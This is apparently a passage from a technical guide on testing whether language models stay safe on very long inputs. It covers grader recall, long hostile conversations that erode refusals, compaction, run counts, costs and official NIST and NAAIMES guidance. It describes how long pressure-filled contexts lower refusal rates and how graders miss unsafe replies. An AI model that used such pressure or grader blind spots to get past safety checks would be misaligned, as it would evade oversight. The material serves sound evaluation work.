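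Testers can adapt LongGuard's repeated-passage control to check whether a model neglects a rule because the rule makes up a shrinking share of the text. They repeat the rule at regular intervals, so its share stays the same at every length. If compliance falls as the text grows with a single copy but stays steady with repeated copies, the shrinking share is a plausible cause. If compliance falls in both versions, length itself probably causes some of the decline.

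However, repeating the rule also makes it more emphatic and puts a copy close to the final request. If the position test shows that a single copy just before the request works as well as many copies, distance from the request probably matters more than the rule's share of the text.

A test that uses hostile conversations should compare them with neutral ones of the same length. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time in an empty context, 92% after 50 turns about cooking and 60% after 50 turns of pressure. Length would then account for about 3 points of the drop, and pressure for the other 32. The final request has to be identical in all three versions, and the tester should ask it in fresh copies of the conversation cut off at several depths. If the failure rate rises with depth, that would indicate that the model's behaviour degrades as the conversation grows, not just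 that longer conversations give it more chances to fail.

### Checking the grader at each length

NAAIMES recommends checking a language-model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound advice, but an average over the whole sample can hide poor grading of long transcripts. Suppose the grader catches 95% of unsafe replies in short transcripts and 40% in long ones. If nine tenths of the unsafe replies in the sample are in short transcripts, overall recall is 89.5%, which looks acceptable.

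The tester should therefore measure recall separately at each length. Estimating a recall of about 75% to within 10 points takes

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 72$$

unsafe transcripts per length, or 360 for five lengths. A test may not produce that many real failures, so the tester can insert known unsafe replies into ordinary transcripts. Some of these should be subtle, because a grader that catches blatant failures may miss the rest. Safe transcripts are necessary too, to measure false alarms. And the tester should report unreadable verdicts separately, since they became common in some classifiers on long inputs.

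### Testing the system that people use

NAAIMES warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. One provider may offer a shorter context than another, or store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which provider they used and any known details of how that provider runs the model. For a long-context test, the record should also include how many tokens actually reached the model.

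Software may cut out part of an input without telling the user. To check for this, a tester can scatter random codes through a few long inputs and ask the model to list them. If every code from one stretch is missing, the software may have removed that stretch.

A long run doesn't necessarily mean a long context if the agent's software uses compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. If this happens at 160,000 tokens, the model never processes a million at once. The tester should run such a system through several compactions, save each summary and check whether it still contains the rule. Repeating the test with compaction switched off, at lengths that fit in the context window, would help to show whether a failure comes from the summary or the model.

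Outsiders usually can't switch off sparse attention, so they must look for its effects by varying where the relevant text is and how it is worded. A developer can also check directly whether the model selected the relevant passage. The tester should record the model version and date, and repeat part of the test after updates. If users resume saved sessions, the test should include resumed sessions, because at least one model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, reconstructs part of its cache only approximately.

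### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs per group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

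The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. With 100 runs per length, which is typical for the tasks in ATLAS, a tester could reliably detect a fall from 95% to about 83%, but not to 90%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running 43 tasks ten times each also gives 430 runs, but ten attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the effective number of runs is

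$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 430 runs give only as much information as 78 independent runs. Reusing the same long filler has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues adjust their margins of error for this when several ATLAS questions share one long text.

Repeated runs also show whether a system fails consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends running each task several times and reporting how much the outcomes vary. Of two systems with the same average, one may always fail on the same few tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. A developer can look for a fix more easily in the first case.

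Using the same tasks at every length reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose that 6% of tasks change from refused to accepted between a short and a long input, and 1% change the other way. The refusal rate still falls by 5 points, but the tester needs only about 220 distinct tasks, each run at both lengths, because tasks with the same result at both lengths add no noise to the comparison.

### What the test costs

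Five lengths, five positions and two types of filler make 50 combinations, or cells. With 430 runs in each cell, the test takes 21,500 runs, or 4,300 at each length. The five lengths add up to 1.261 million tokens, so the test uses about 5.4 billion input tokens. About four fifths of these come from the million-token inputs.

At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, this costs about $27,000. Each extra dollar per million tokens adds $5,400, and some providers may charge more per token for long inputs. The harmless twins double the cost.

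Caching can reduce the cost. If two prompts begin with the same text, a provider can reuse the keys and values of that text and charge less for it. It can't reuse anything after the first difference, because the keys and values of all later tokens may depend on that difference. The provider can therefore reuse nearly the whole prompt when the harmful passage is at the end of the filler, but none of it when the passage is at the start. Over the five positions, half of the text is reusable on average.

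Suppose the tester uses each filler for ten tasks, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused text. Each filler costs the full price the first time, so the total cost falls by about 40%. This estimate ignores any fee for storing the cache. Sharing fillers also makes the runs less independent.

If the tester only wants to know whether length matters on average, they can save many more runs by spreading 430 runs per length evenly over the ten combinations of position and filler.

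| Design, including harmless twins | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 runs in each of 50 cells | 43,000 | 10.8 billion | $54,000 |
| The same, with caching | 43,000 | 10.8 billion | $32,000 |
| 430 runs per length | 4,300 | 1.1 billion | $5,400 |
| 220 tasks, each run at every length | 2,200 | 0.55 billion | $2,800 |

The third design has only 43 harmful runs in each cell. A tester comparing two cells could reliably detect a fall from 95% to about 74%, but would probably miss a smaller one. A tester could sensibly start with a small design and then add runs where safety seems weakest. Dropping the million-token inputs would cut the cost by four fifths, but the test could then not support any claim about contexts longer than 200,000 tokens.

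These figures cover single replies and leave out the repeated-passage control, the neutral conversations, the output tokens and the grader. The grader can add a lot to the cost if it reads the whole input again. Testing agents costs more because the software resends the history to the model at every step. A ten-step task with a million tokens of history uses about 10 million input tokens. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the task would cost 1.9 times as much as a single reply instead of ten times.

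### What 300 runs without a failure prove

The bound of about $3/n$ that applied to OpenAI's sessions after the pause holds for any test with $n$ independent runs and no failure. It is the failure rate $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure in those runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 474 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

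The bound applies only to the conditions in the test. If the 300 runs were spread evenly over five lengths, there were only 60 at the longest, and the bound for that length alone is about 5%. The bound also holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of those the system will face. An attacker looking for a weak spot will choose the worst combination of length, position and wording, where the failure rate may be far above the average.

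A grader that misses unsafe replies also weakens the bound. If it catches only a quarter of them, which was the average recall of LongGuard's classifiers on the longest inputs, 300 runs with no reported failure give about as much evidence as 75 runs with a grader that catches them all. The failure rate could then be as high as 4%.

### Reading the curves

The next table gives invented results for four tests, each at 1,000, 50,000 and 1 million tokens. If we ignore false alarms, the corrected rate is the rate of unsafe replies the grader found, divided by the grader's recall. Dividing the corrected rate by the share of harmless tasks the model completed gives a rough estimate of how often it attempts a harmful task, if the harmful tasks and their harmless twins are equally difficult.

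| Test | Harmless tasks completed (%) | Unsafe replies found (%) | Grader's recall (%) | Unsafe replies, corrected (%) | Harmful tasks attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 60, 30 | 9, 6, 3 | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 7, 3 | 11, 11, 11 |
| B | 90, 90, 90 | 9, 18, 27 | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 20, 30 | 11, 22, 33 |
| C | 90, 90, 90 | 9, 9, 9 | 90, 45, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 11, 22, 33 |
| D | 90, 60, 30 | 9, 9, 9 | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 17, 33 |

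In test A, the model attempts the same share of harmful tasks at every input length but completes fewer of them as the input grows. It appears safer only because it has become less able. In test B, the model remains able but becomes less safe as the input grows, which is the result a long-context safety test is designed to catch.

Tests C and D both show 9% unsafe replies at every length, so a reader given only this figure would conclude that length has no effect. In C, the model behaves exactly as in B, but the grader misses more of its failures as the context grows. In D, the grader works well, but the model attempts three times as many harmful tasks at a million tokens as at 1,000 and performs too poorly to complete most of them. As with Grok 4 Fast, the danger is that a more capable later version could complete them.

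Correcting for the grader has limits. If it also raises false alarms on a share $f$ of safe replies, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\text{share found unsafe}-f}{\text{recall}-f}$$

With $f$ at 2%, the last corrected figure in test C falls from 30% to 25%. The recall is also an estimate. If the true recall could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the corrected rate without false alarms could be anywhere from 22.5% to 45%. When recall is this low, the tester should improve the grader and mark the transcripts again.

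Once the tester has established a real fall in safety, the controls can help find its cause. If the model follows a repeated rule at every length but neglects a single copy in a long text, repeating the rule may be a good remedy. If the refusal rate stays steady after long neutral conversations but falls after hostile ones, the developer should work on the model's resistance to pressure. If safety falls only after compaction, the developer should examine the summaries.

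In a test with 50 cells, some will also look bad by chance. Even if the true refusal rate is 95% everywhere, the lowest of 50 cells with 430 runs each will typically show about 92.5%. According to Princeton University, NIST's draft says that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the worst case, which makes sense for safety. But the tester should retest the worst-looking cell on new tasks before reporting its failure rate. NAAIMES similarly asks evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of tasks and report results from another.

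### Beyond the longest length tested

A trend fitted to the measured points may not hold for longer inputs. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at 1,000 tokens, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each tenfold increase in length halves the odds. The refusal rate is then about 90% at 10,000 tokens and 83% at 100,000. Extending the trend to a million tokens gives a prediction of 70%.

More data at the first three lengths would narrow the margin of error around that 70%, but the margin would still be valid only if the line keeps its shape. Real systems can change abruptly, for example when software starts to summarise the history or cut out the middle, when the input becomes longer than any text in training, or when a sparse layer has to leave out text that it could previously include.

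Measured results have already departed from such trends. If Hadeliya and colleagues had stopped at 50,000 tokens, they would have missed the collapse of Grok 4 Fast. Even the direction of a trend can change, as it did for GPT-4.1-nano's refusals.

Model rankings don't reliably hold at longer context lengths either. When Huang and colleagues extended their scores from 128,000 tokens to a million, 20 of 26 models changed rank. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from seventh to fifth. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but they suggest that a buyer who wants the safest model at a million tokens shouldn't choose one from results at 100,000.

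A tester can interpolate between two tested lengths with more confidence, provided the results at both are similar and the system has no known threshold between them. For contexts longer than the longest test, the developer can run more tests or limit the product to the longest tested length.

### What official guidance says about length

Official guidance covers many of the steps above but gives little advice on input length. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the draft's three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, and doesn't mention length. Princeton University quotes a passage from the draft on how prompt format and conditions in the task environment can affect results without showing up in the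 statistics. Length could have the same effect, but Princeton's own list of conditions to vary, which includes wording, data formats and simulated technical faults, doesn't include it.

NIST has also published a more technical report, AI 800-3, on the statistics of such tests. It recommends a type of regression that separates differences between models from differences in question difficulty, and demonstrates it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. A tester could add context length to the regression as another variable, although a smooth curve might still hide a sudden drop. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method for building customised assessments. An organisation could use it to design a long-context test, but NIST doesn't suggest one in the announcement.

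Under NAAIMES's July 2026 guide, which builds on the AI 800-2 draft, evaluators should calculate how many test items they need, run several trials per item, report margins of error and keep full logs. The guide treats context length only as something that may differ between providers, and doesn't call for tests at several lengths.

The guide also leaves out most of what a long-context safety test measures. It excludes refusal tests, agents that work on long tasks, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and how to interpret results. NAAIMES says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, refers readers to other documents for details, and may cover the excluded areas in future publications.

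NAAIMES says test conditions should reflect real use as far as is practical, a general principle that could fill part of this gap. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate this kind of validity. The guide doesn't explicitly say that a product with a million-token window needs tests on very long inputs, though a strict reader could conclude this. A developer could therefore follow the guide's specific instructions, use only prompts of 1,000 tokens and never report how the product behaves at its advertised context lengths.
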